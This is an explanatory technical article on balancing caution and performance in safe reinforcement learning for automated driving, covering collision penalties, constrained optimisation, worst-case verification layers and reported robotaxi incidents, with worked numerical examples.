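# Balancing caution and performance in safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

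## What does it mean for a learned driving policy to be too cautious?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In automated driving, engineers have a simulated car attempt a manoeuvre repeatedly, and the training procedure strengthens the choices that led to good outcomes. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep such a program from doing harm, both during training and afterwards. The most obvious harm in driving is a collision, and a car can avoid most collisions by hardly moving. Much of the research therefore also deals with how to make a car safe without making it so hesitant that it becomes slow, uncomfortable, or even a hazard to the traffic behind it.

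*Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty*, Kamran's 2024 doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, studies this problem at an intersection where the car cannot see everything. Suppose a parked van hides part of the crossing road. The automated car, or ego vehicle, has to cross a lane where other cars have priority. The area where its path meets that lane is called the conflict zone. A car may be coming from behind the van, but usually there is none.

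### The learning problem

The state is everything about this scene that matters for the decision: where every car is, how fast it is going, and whether its driver intends to give way. The ego vehicle only ever has a partial observation of the state. In Kamran's set-up, the observation holds the ego vehicle's own speed, acceleration and distance to the far side, a noisy distance and speed for each visible car, and, for each crossing lane, the speed limit and where the view ends. Very different states can produce the same observation, since a driver who is about to brake looks, for a moment, the same as one who is about to hold speed. Kamran therefore gives the program its last five observations instead of one. At one decision every 0.3 seconds, these span 1.2 seconds, which can be enough to show that the other car is slowing down.

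At each decision the program picks one of three actions, a jerk of −1.5, 0 or +1.5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt. One step at 1.5 changes the car's acceleration by 0.45 metres per second squared, which is like a gentle push on the pedal.

After each action comes a reward. A common scheme pays 1 when the car reaches the far side, −λ when it collides (λ is a penalty that the designer chooses) and 0 at every other step. Nothing in this scheme mentions time. The pressure to hurry comes from the discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The return is the discounted sum

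G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Take γ = 0.99 for illustration. A car that gets across after 30 steps, or 9 seconds, earns 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74. A car that takes 70 steps, or 21 seconds, earns 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49. Both arrive unharmed, and the slower one has lost a third of its return.

A policy is the rule that maps what the car observes to an action, and training aims at the policy with the highest expected return. A useful quantity along the way is the Q-value, written Q(s, a): the average return if the car takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

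Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the next action a′, and E denotes an average over everything that chance may bring. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best thing the car can do next.

In the van example, suppose that moving off now gives a 98% chance of arriving after 30 steps and a 2% chance of a collision after 10 steps, with λ = 1. The Q-value is 0.98 × 0.740 − 0.02 × 0.904 ≈ 0.71. If the car waits until the view is clear, it is certain to get across, but only after 70 steps, so the Q-value is 0.49. Moving off now therefore has the higher Q-value, even though a 2% chance of a collision is unacceptable on the road. A larger penalty is the obvious fix, but it causes other problems.

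Two algorithms appear often in this literature. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns from stored experience to estimate the Q-value of each action, so the car can take the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters directly, using experience that the current policy has just collected.

### Caution that buys nothing

Conservativeness here means performance given up for caution beyond what the required level of safety needs. A slow policy is not necessarily too cautious. If fast traffic really does come out from behind the van, creeping forward is the right way to drive. Experiments therefore need a safety requirement set beforehand and a comparison with another policy that also meets it. If one policy crosses in 20 seconds, and another crosses in 12 with the same safety and no more discomfort, the slower policy wastes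 at least 8 seconds. It may waste more, since nobody knows how fast the best possible policy would be.

Training can make a policy too cautious. In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) note that a policy that learns to reduce risk in hard scenes is often too conservative when uncertainty is high, but that a reward that penalizes delay more heavily produces faster and riskier driving. An overly cautious policy keeps the car waiting at the line even when the gap is long and nothing else prevents it from going.

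Excess caution can also come from the verification layer, a checkable module with no learned parts that tests each proposed action against worst-case assumptions and overrides the unsafe ones. When the policy proposes to go, the layer blocks the action because it assumes that a car is approaching at the speed limit just behind the edge of the van. Usually there is no such car. Kamran and colleagues point out that a layer that always assumes the worst sensor noise and that every driver is distracted will interrupt the policy needlessly. A layer that instead waits until the last moment and brakes at 10 metres per second squared interrupts rarely, but each interruption is close to the hardest stop an ordinary car can make.

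A car may wait too long because its policy never proposes to go or because its safety layer blocks the policy's proposal. More training can help only with the first problem, and loosening the layer's assumptions can help only with the second. An engineer can tell them apart in a simulator by checking, whenever the car waits, whether the layer would have allowed a faster action. If so, the policy caused the wait. If the policy proposed the faster action and the layer refused it, the engineer can replay the scene to check whether that action would have led to a conflict.

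Whether a safety layer is too cautious depends on how many harmless actions it refuses for each dangerous one, judged against the required level of safety. Refusing an action that would have been harmless is not automatically excessive, since a safety guarantee has to cover the hidden car that might have been there. Training can also make the layer's caution look like excessive caution in the policy, because a policy penalized for every override learns to stay well inside the layer's limits.

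### Measuring it

A collision rate cannot detect any of this. A car that never leaves the stop line has a perfect one.

Kamran provides a less extreme case. He compared several agents on 30 benchmark scenarios in simulation, all of them behind the same verification layer. One was a rule-based agent that simply takes the fastest action the layer allows. Another was a DQN. Neither collided with anything. In the setting with noiseless sensors, where each other driver had a 30% chance of being willing to yield, the rule-based agent needed 7.7 seconds on average to cross and the DQN needed 20.0. Judged by collisions the two are tied. (Zero collisions in 30 trials is also weak evidence of safety. If the trials were independent, a true rate of nearly 10% would still produce that result one time in twenty. The reason to believe that these agents are safe is the logic of the layer, and the count adds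 little to it.)

Average crossing time can reveal excess caution, but it is misleading if it includes attempts that end in a crash. In a separate experiment with PPO policies, Kamran measured the length of each attempt until it ended in either success or a crash, which makes a policy that crashes early look quick. Success rate, the share of attempts that reach the far side within the time allowed, avoids this problem. It also penalizes a car that never sets off, though it does not distinguish a fast crossing from one that finishes just within the limit.

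Then there is comfort. The usual measure is the average absolute jerk over a drive. A more specific one looks at safety interference, the moments when the verification layer replaces the policy's action with its own. Engineers can count these moments, but a count treats a nudge and a violent stop alike. Kamran's measure adds up the squares of all the emergency jerks and divides by the number of attempts:

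J = Σ (emergency jerk)² / number of attempts

The emergency jerk in these tests could reach 5 metres per second cubed, so one full-strength intervention adds 25 to J. In the noiseless setting, the rule-based agent scored 83.6, equivalent to more than three full-strength interventions per crossing. The DQN scored 10.8, equivalent to less than half of one. Because the jerk is squared, four interventions at half strength add as much to J as one at full strength. This is a reasonable way to weigh discomfort, but J alone does not distinguish frequent small corrections from rare large ones, so a careful study would also report the number of interventions.

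The DQN's extra 12 seconds were not all wasted, since they came with a much smoother ride. A better comparison is with a third agent in the same test, which had learned the whole distribution of returns and not only the average. At its most comfortable setting, it crossed in 11.8 seconds, again without a collision. Its interference cost was 10.0, so it depended slightly less on the layer than the DQN did. About 8 of the DQN's 20 seconds therefore added neither safety nor comfort. The comparison favors the third agent a little, because Kamran tried ten settings and reported the best, but a gap of 8 seconds is large enough to allow for some bias.

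### What over-caution costs on real roads

An unnecessary wait wastes seconds in a simulator but can have more serious consequences on a public road. The best-documented cases involve robotaxis, especially those of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. These cases show how serious the consequences can be, but they do not test the methods that Kamran and others propose, because the commercial cars run different software and public crash reports rarely reveal which component caused a stop.

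Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026, all serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those 48, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver would have stopped. In another 13 the Waymo was moving, in 6 it was yielding, and in 4 it had stopped for a passenger. In the last, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles. Given these details, the number of rear-end crashes is not proof that Waymos brake erratically.

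Rear-end crashes should also be measured as a rate, not only counted. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas, excluding freeways. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers struck Waymos from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars. That is 40% less often, although the confidence interval for the ratio (0.35 to 1.03) just includes no difference. These crashes still made up a fifth of Waymo's total, compared with only about a tenth of the human total, because Waymo's rate of other crashes was even further below the human rate. We should expect a large share of rear-end crashes from a car that seldom causes a crash itself, whether or not it brakes too much.

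The few crashes to which the Waymo did contribute are better evidence of over-caution. According to Understanding AI, the car's own mistakes were almost always due to excessive caution, as it stopped where it should not have or for too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. A rule of "when in doubt, stop" had created the danger, although the Waymo itself did not hit anyone.

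This conclusion rests on a journalist's reading of Waymo's own reports, and one case may contradict it. In Santa Monica, a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it hit a child near a school at drop-off time. The reviewers thought it was unclear whether the car should have been driving more slowly before it braked.

Sudden braking also hurts people inside the car. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* cites figures that the news site TechCrunch found in US workplace-safety records. The contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in three cities in 2025, largely from aggressive braking, and one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports more than 20 injuries for Waymo and Amazon's Zoox combined,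 including sprains, back pain and whiplash. A hard stop is overcautious only if there was nothing to stop for. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026), drawing on the same TechCrunch report, says that nonexistent debris often triggered the braking. None of the three articles gives the miles driven, so the injury rate is unknown.

Too little caution brought a heavier penalty. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway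 rides in every market, for the second time that year (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune).

Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Its main defence is that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but that figure does not count cars that drive among road workers without hitting any of them. It is also unclear whether a more cautious policy would have helped, because a car that does not recognise a closure can drive into it at any level of caution. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) notes that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

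## Why do collision penalties produce drivers that are either timid or unsafe?

The most direct way to make a learned driver safer is to raise the penalty for crashing. But if the reward is 1 for arriving and −λ for a collision, the designer can only adjust λ to control both how safely and how quickly the car drives.

### The crash risk that a penalty accepts

Suppose the car at the parked van can go now and arrive after 20 steps, or wait for a clear view and arrive without any risk after 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the early arrival is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 and the late one 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. Let p be the probability that going now ends in a collision, and assume for simplicity that the collision happens at once, so that its penalty counts in full. Going has the higher expected return when

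(1 − p) × 0.818 − p × λ > 0.605

or, after rearranging, when

p < 0.213 / (0.818 + λ).

With λ = 0.1, the best policy goes whenever p is below about 0.23. With λ = 1 the limit is 0.12, and with λ = 10 it is 0.02. Raising λ lowers the limit, but no finite λ brings it to zero. By choosing λ, the designer decides what chance of a crash the car should accept to save 30 steps, or 9 seconds.

Even 2% is far too high. To bring the limit down to one in a million, λ would have to be about 213,000, and a network can hardly learn from a penalty of that size. An error of one in a million in the estimated collision probability would change the value of going by 0.21, as much as the whole time saving is worth. Training cannot provide that precision, because a run of two million steps, at around 50 steps per attempt, contains about 40,000 attempts, and a one-in-a-million crash will probably not happen in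 any of them.

A large penalty can also stop the car altogether. Never crossing earns 0, and with λ = 10, going has a negative expected return once p exceeds about 0.076. If the risk is 8% at every opportunity and the view won't get any clearer, the car gets the highest return by never crossing.

Much of the trouble comes from scenes that the car cannot tell apart. Suppose that 100 approaches to the van look identical, but in 3 of them the van hides a vehicle that would hit the ego vehicle. Then p is 0.03 every time. With λ = 10, the car waits in all 100, 97 times unnecessarily. With λ = 1, it goes in all 100 and crashes in 3. No value of λ makes it wait in only those 3. The car might manage this by creeping forward for a better view, if the policy learns to do so.

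### Turning the penalty up

Kamran trained PPO policies at simulated intersections with the collision penalty λ set to 0.10, 0.11, 0.14 and 0.20, gave each the same amount of training, and tracked how often they crashed and how long their attempts lasted. Higher penalties made the policies safer but much slower, and the policy with the highest penalty still crashed sometimes.

The direction of this result agrees with the arithmetic, but its size is harder to trust. In the example above, doubling λ from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers the limit only from 0.23 to 0.21. A car makes dozens of decisions in each crossing, so this small shift could add up. But some of the policies had not fully converged when training stopped, and such policies can be slow for reasons unrelated to λ.

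The sweep covers only four values of λ between 0.10 and 0.20, which is limited evidence for Kamran's other conclusion, that penalties force a difficult trade-off between safety and speed. Even at λ = 0.20, the penalty for a crash is only a fifth of the reward for a success, so a policy that maximizes this reward perfectly should still crash now and then. The sweep doesn't show what would happen at λ = 10. The argument about rare events and cars that never set off is a better case against large penalties, along with Kamran's separate point that a penalty acts only through training. It gives no protection in situations that training rarely or never produced, or where later training has overwritten what the network learned earlier.

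Designers can counteract the caution that a collision penalty produces by also penalizing the car for running out of time. Isele and colleagues found in 2018 that higher timeout penalties produced a faster but riskier policy, according to Kamran. In the example with λ = 1, if a car that waits has a 20% chance of running out of time, the acceptable crash probability rises from 12% to 18% because waiting is worth less. Adding a timeout penalty worth 1 after discounting raises it to 29%. A penalty for each override by the verification layer also enters this calculation and affects how readily the car sets off.

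### A penalty tuned for one kind of traffic

With enough tuning, a designer might still find a λ that gives tolerable driving in one simulator. Kamran warns that the resulting policy may not transfer to denser traffic, less cooperative drivers or noisier sensors.

In denser traffic, waiting takes longer. If the wait grows from 50 steps to 100, the value of waiting falls from 0.605 to 0.366, and with λ = 1 the acceptable crash probability rises from 0.12 to 0.25. Even a policy retrained in the new traffic with the same penalty would take about twice the risk at each gap.

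The risk of pushing into a lane depends on how often other drivers give way. Suppose pushing in causes a crash with one in five of the drivers who refuse. If 70% of drivers give way, the risk is 6%, and a policy with λ = 1 learns to push in. If only 30% do, the risk rises to 14%, which is above the policy's limit of 12%, but the network will keep pushing in because it learned its values among more cooperative drivers. Similarly, if the sensors are noisier than in training, a gap measured at 40 metres is more often only 30 metres, but the network still attaches the old value to the reading.

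Kamran sees two solutions, both with drawbacks. The designer can retrain the policy from scratch for every new environment. Or the designer can use a larger penalty to train a more conservative policy in the old environment, and accept slow driving wherever the extra caution is unnecessary.

### Letting training find the penalty

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer specifies an acceptable level of harm instead of a penalty, and training finds the penalty that achieves that level. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) traces to Altman's 1999 work.

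The first step is to take collisions out of the reward and put them into a separate cost, say 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets a budget d. If J_R is the expected return of a policy π and J_C its expected total cost, the task is to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

When a crash ends the attempt and discounting is ignored, J_C is the probability of a crash per attempt, so a budget of 0.01 allows one crash per hundred attempts.

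Ordinary training cannot handle a constraint directly, so most methods fold it back into a single objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a variable penalty that is also written λ:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

Training alternates between two updates. One improves the policy for the current λ, exactly as if λ were an ordinary collision penalty. The other compares the crash rate with the budget and corrects the penalty:

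λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. Take d = 0.01, η = 10 and a starting value of λ = 1. If the policy crashes in 5% of attempts, λ rises by 10 × 0.04 to 1.4. If it still crashes in 4%, λ rises to 1.7. Once the rate drops to 0.5%, which is safer than the budget requires, λ falls by 0.05 and the policy can afford to hurry a little. Ideally the penalty settles where the crash rate meets the budget.

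Adjusting the multiplier to meet a crash budget solves the problem of denser traffic, at least during training. If longer waits lead the policy to take riskier gaps, the crash rate exceeds the budget and the multiplier rises until the rate is back within it. A budget is also easier to discuss than a penalty, since a regulator can judge whether one crash in ten thousand crossings is acceptable but can hardly do the same for λ = 7.3.

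Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics*, tested the approach on merging among drivers who varied in how likely they were to cooperate and in how they did so. They showed that a reward engineered for one kind of traffic may no longer produce the best behaviour when the traffic changes. Constrained algorithms with a simple reward and cost stayed safe and efficient without retuning. However, the multiplier changes only during training, so a finished policy cannot raise its own penalty when it meets less cooperative drivers than it trained with.

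### Training can miss the budget

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tested five constrained methods on three simulated driving tasks: overtaking on a two-lane highway, crossing an intersection and negotiating a T-junction, the last two without traffic lights. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side each added 10 to the safety cost, which was limited to an average of 0.01 per attempt. Ignoring discounting, that limit allows about one such event in a thousand attempts, or two in the 2,000 test runs. Their own method, COX-Q, had 12 collisions at the intersection, 21 at the T-junction and 99 when overtaking.

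Li and colleagues set the budget almost at zero so that the methods would keep working to reduce the cost. In the overtaking task, other cars in the simulator changed lanes instantly and without signalling, which made some collisions hard to avoid. The researchers also trained each driving policy only once, from a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

In the overtaking task, a rival method had 97 collisions, practically the same as COX-Q, but it also failed to finish within the 60-second limit in 887 of its 2,000 runs. COX-Q never timed out. The rival's hesitation did not make it measurably safer, so replacing a hand-set penalty with a budget does not by itself prevent excess caution. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how COX-Q explores. When changing an action to increase expected reward would also raise the expected cost, COX-Q looks for a nearby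 change that makes neither worse.

Errors in the network's cost estimates help to explain the missed budgets. The policy tends to choose actions with a low estimated cost, including some whose cost the network has underestimated. The multiplier relies on the same estimates, so it can fall when it should rise. In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also point to the sparsity of the cost signal. As crashes become rare, so do the examples that could teach the policy to avoid the remaining ones.

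Their own comparison fits this. Across four simulated urban scenarios, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, collided in 12% of attempts on average. Adding a Lagrange multiplier lowered this to 10%, a difference smaller than the standard deviations of 7 and 5 percentage points. Their new method, which constrains predicted risk instead of waiting for crashes, collided in 4%. It also models how other drivers react, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the constraint alone.

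The designer still has to define the cost, which can go wrong in familiar ways. When Li and colleagues assigned a lower cost to leaving the road than to a collision, the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding other vehicles. When they based the cost on time to collision, a common measure of near misses, the policy learned faster at first but ended up worse. Their best design assigned the same cost to every kind of failure.

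### Warning the policy before the crash

If crashes are too rare to learn from, training could extract more from each one. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tests a framework for this called SRPL. After each drive, SRPL labels every moment before a collision or road departure with the number of steps remaining until it. A second network learns to predict this number as a probability distribution over the next 60 steps, in bins of two, and the policy receives the prediction alongside its normal observations. One crash thus yields dozens of training examples, and the policy gets a signal of danger before any collision or departure happens.

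The tests used recorded traffic from two large driving datasets, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. A simulator replayed the scenes and let the surrounding cars react. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained five constrained algorithms on 5,000 scenes from each dataset, with and without SRPL's predictions, and evaluated them on 1,000 others. Each table cell gives the result without SRPL, then with it. The cost is 2 for each step in which the car collides or is off the road.

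| Algorithm | Waymo: reached destination | Waymo: mean cost | nuPlan: reached destination | nuPlan: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 90% | 2.03 → 1.54 | 72% → 66% | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 67% → 92% | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71% | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| P3O | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25 | 78% → 85% | 3.24 → 2.75 |
| OnCRPO | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60 | 92% → 74% | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| CPO | 88% → 82% | 2.00 → 1.52 | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |

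Only P3O improved on every measure. CPO, which restricts how far each update may move the policy, became safer but reached its destination less often on both datasets, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe it as having become conservative. On nuPlan, TRPO-PID reached its destination more often, but its safety cost doubled. The trade-off between safety and performance therefore remains, and which of the two suffers depends on the algorithm and the data.

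SRPL helped most clearly under sensor noise. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the simulated lidar, plain CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10, even at fairly low noise levels. With SRPL, it stayed below 3 at every level they tried. This kind of change makes a tuned penalty fail, although real rain or fog does not distort lidar so neatly.

The success rates overstate how well the policies drove, because a car could leave the road and still reach its destination. P3O with SRPL reached the destination in 93% of the Waymo scenes and left the road in 9%, so it must have done both in some of them. The recorded human drives had a mean cost of 0.16 on these scenes, and the best learned policy's cost was seven times that. The significance tests compared 1,000 scenes, but each algorithm had only four training runs, so the tests are good evidence that these particular policies differ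 and weaker evidence that a new training run would give the same result.

### When the penalty will not settle

A Lagrange multiplier adjusted in response to the crash rate can also fail to settle on a stable value, or produce a bad policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a DQN with a Lagrange multiplier as one of its baselines. On a two-lane road, this version avoided collisions in 96.9% of episodes, compared with 8.6% for a plain DQN with a weighted collision penalty. At an on-ramp it did worse than the plain DQN, avoiding collisions in 57.1% of episodes compared with 97.3%.

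Both failures appeared in the merging task. The plain DQN hardly ever crashed, but it completed the merge in only 59.3% of episodes, so in more than a third of them it neither crashed nor merged. The Lagrangian DQN merged in 57.1% of episodes and crashed in the rest. Neither version ever succeeded at leaving the highway.

This baseline is not a fair test of Lagrangian methods as a class. It crashed in more than four-fifths of its training episodes in the exit task, which suggests that it never learned the task, and more careful tuning might have helped. Still, the same algorithm worked well on one stretch of road and failed badly on another, which a self-adjusting penalty should prevent.

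Yan and colleagues' framework rewards the ego vehicle for speed only while it keeps a safe distance, and blocks actions that would bring it closer than that. It uses neither a budget nor a multiplier. It had no collisions in the three ordinary tasks and merged in 89.8% of episodes. However, the simulator supplied the exact positions of all vehicles, and the ego vehicle's top speed was 10 metres per second, which is slow for a highway.

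In an ablation, the researchers removed one component at a time to measure how much each contributed to safety. When neighbouring cars forced their way into the lane, the full system avoided collisions in 92.9% of episodes. That fell to 87.1% without the special reward, and to 38.8% without the component that picks a permitted action when the first choice is unsafe. Removing the component that selects which neighbours the system checks had about as large an effect as removing the action-picking component. In this test, at least, checking actions did far more for safety than shaping the reward.

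### What an average permits

Even a method that met its budget exactly would still take risks arbitrarily, and better training cannot fix this. In the earlier example of 100 identical approaches with a 3% risk each, the best policy under a budget of one crash per hundred goes in a random third of the approaches and waits in the rest. Its crash rate is 1%, as required, but it takes the full 3% risk each time it goes, and nothing about the scene justifies going in one approach and waiting in the next.

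Setting the crash budget to zero does not help, because a crash rate cannot be negative and so the penalty multiplier can rise but never fall. Every crash in training makes the penalty permanently larger, and the policy drifts towards never moving. Some methods apply the budget to the average of the worst outcomes (CVaR), which is stricter than using the average of all outcomes but still describes many attempts together. Whether the ego vehicle can stop on a particular occasion if a car comes out from behind a van depends on its speed, its brakes and how far it can see, and these must be checked before it moves.

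## How does worst-case verification decide which actions are allowed?

The verification layer designed by Kamran and colleagues makes this check before every action, without estimating how likely it is that the van hides a car. For each action open to the policy, it calculates where the ego vehicle would be at the next decision if everyone else did the worst that the assumptions permit. It allows the action only if the ego vehicle could then still stop before the conflict zone or leave it in time.

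### The three worst cases

In the crossing lane, a hidden car may be driving at the speed limit from the nearest point that the ego vehicle cannot see. A detected car in that lane may be closer and faster than measured, each by three standard deviations of the sensor noise, and may accelerate up to the speed limit. In the ego vehicle's own lane, the measurements of the car in front may be wrong by just as much, and that car may brake to a standstill. The ego vehicle has to stay safe whether any one of these things happens or all of them happen at once.

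The hidden car is called the ghost vehicle. One per lane is enough, because on a fixed path a car that starts further back or drives more slowly always arrives later. If the ego vehicle gets clear before the ghost vehicle arrives, it also gets clear before any real car that might be in the hidden stretch.

Allowing for sensor error can greatly change a car's predicted arrival time. Suppose the sensors place a car 40 m from the centre of the conflict zone, driving at 6 m/s, with standard deviations of 1 m and 2 m/s. In the worst case, taken as three standard deviations, the car is 37 m away and driving at 12 m/s. If the zone begins 2 m before its centre and the driver accelerates at 1 m/s² up to 13.9 m/s, the car reaches the zone in about 2.6 seconds. If it started from its measured position and kept its measured speed, it would take 6.3 seconds.

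### Stopping short or getting clear

The ego vehicle has two possible fail-safe manoeuvres. It can brake hard and come to rest before the conflict zone, or it can accelerate hard and leave the zone before anyone else arrives. Each has a safety margin, which Kamran and colleagues set to 0.5 metres for stopping and 0.5 seconds for leaving. For a car at speed v whose distance to the centre of the zone is d, with a zone of width w and braking at b, the tests are

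stop: d − w/2 − v²/(2b) > 0.5 m

leave: (other car's earliest arrival) − (ego vehicle's exit) > 0.5 s.

Kamran's thesis describes the time gap this way in words, but its printed formula subtracts the other car's arrival time from the ego vehicle's exit time. That formula would allow a crossing only if the ego vehicle were still in the zone half a second after the other car reached it. This is presumably a misprint, since the simulated cars did not collide.

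A state counts as safe if the ego vehicle passes the stop test for every crossing lane, or the leave test for every crossing lane. With two lanes to cross, the ego vehicle must be able to stop before both or clear both. It is not allowed to cross the near lane and wait in the middle, even where there is room.

To check an action, the layer simulates it for one decision step, moves the other cars as the worst cases dictate, and applies the two tests to the result. The actions that pass make up the safe action set:

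A_safe = {a : after one step of a, in the worst case, the car can still stop short or get clear}.

If the policy proposes an action outside this set, the layer replaces it with a fail-safe manoeuvre, which may be much harsher than any action the policy can choose.

### A worked example

The ego vehicle is driving at 8 m/s towards a conflict zone that starts 14 m ahead and ends 18 m ahead. It can brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The crossing lane has a speed limit of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), and the car can see 30 m of it, measured from the centre of the zone. To simplify the arithmetic, the policy decides once per second whether to brake at 1.5 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 1.5 m/s², whereas Kamran's policy would choose a jerk.

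If the car holds its speed for 1 second, it is then 6 m from the near edge of the zone and needs 8 m to stop, so it fails the stop test. The far edge is 10 m away. Accelerating at 2 m/s², the car covers 8t + t² metres in t seconds, so it reaches the far edge in 1.10 s. During that first second, the ghost vehicle has driven 13.9 m, which leaves it 30 − 13.9 − 2 = 14.1 m from its own edge of the zone. It arrives there in 14.1 / 13.9 = 1.01 s. The gap, calculated from the unrounded times, is about −0.08 s, so the car also fails the leave test.

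With 40 m of visible lane, the ghost vehicle still has 24.1 m to go after the first second and arrives in 1.73 s. The gap grows to 0.63 s, and holding speed passes. The same steps for all three actions give:

| | Brake at 1.5 m/s² | Hold speed | Accelerate at 1.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 1 s | 8 − 0.75 = 7.25 m | 8 m | 8 + 0.75 = 8.75 m |
| Speed afterwards | 6.5 m/s | 8 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
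| Distance to near edge | 14 − 7.25 = 6.75 m | 14 − 8 = 6 m | 14 − 8.75 = 5.25 m |
| Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | 6.5²/8 = 5.28 m | 8²/8 = 8 m | 9.5²/8 = 11.28 m |
| Room left (must exceed 0.5 m) | **1.47 m** | −2 m | −6.03 m |
| Distance to far edge | 10.75 m | 10 m | 9.25 m |
| Equation for exit time | 6.5t + t² = 10.75 | 8t + t² = 10 | 9.5t + t² = 9.25 |
| Exit time | 1.37 s | 1.10 s | 0.89 s |
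| Time gap, 30 m visible (must exceed 0.5 s) | 1.01 − 1.37 = −0.35 s | 1.01 − 1.10 = −0.08 s | 1.01 − 0.89 = 0.12 s |
| Time gap, 40 m visible | 1.73 − 1.37 = 0.37 s | **1.73 − 1.10 = 0.63 s** | **1.73 − 0.89 = 0.84 s** |

(Bold marks a passed test. The gaps come from unrounded times.)

The safe action set contains only braking when 30 m of lane is visible, and all three actions when 40 m is visible. Braking is allowed in both cases because the car can stop short regardless of any ghost vehicle.

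Worst-case verification can allow a higher speed while forbidding a lower one. Accelerating becomes safe once 35.2 m of the lane is visible, but holding speed becomes safe only at 38.1 m. Between these distances, the car may slow down or speed up but may not hold its speed, because it would be moving too fast to stop and too slowly to get clear. A policy that has learned smooth trade-offs could easily propose holding speed in this range.

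The example also assumes that the brakes act at once. Kamran and colleagues instead limit the jerk during emergency braking. With a limit of 5 m/s³, a car already braking at 1.5 m/s² needs half a second to reach 4 m/s². It would then stop only 0.51 m before the zone, which just passes the check. Kamran and colleagues found that a lower jerk limit made the rule-based agent slower but more comfortable.

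The width of the zone matters as much. Kamran treats cars as points and sets the width to half the sum of a car's length and width, which is 3.25 m for a car measuring 4.5 by 2 m. If distances are measured between the cars' centres, this is too narrow. Two such cars crossing at a right angle can touch whenever both centres are within 3.25 m of the crossing point, so the zone should be 6.5 m wide. In the example with 30 m of visible lane, a 6.5 m zone would leave only 0.22 m after braking, so no action would pass and the layer would have to make an emergency stop immediately.

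### Why checking one step is enough

Worst-case verification allows an action only if the ego vehicle will still have a fail-safe manoeuvre afterwards, whatever other drivers do within the assumed limits on their behaviour. If the vehicle has such a manoeuvre when it starts, then by induction it has one at every later decision. If no action passes, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre that it verified one step earlier.

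In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) state the general principle that a system starting in a provably safe state always has a sequence of provably safe actions available. They also note that the actions a verification layer can verify as safe are a subset of the safe actions. The layer may therefore reject a safe action, but it never approves an unsafe one, provided that its model covers everything that can happen in the real world.

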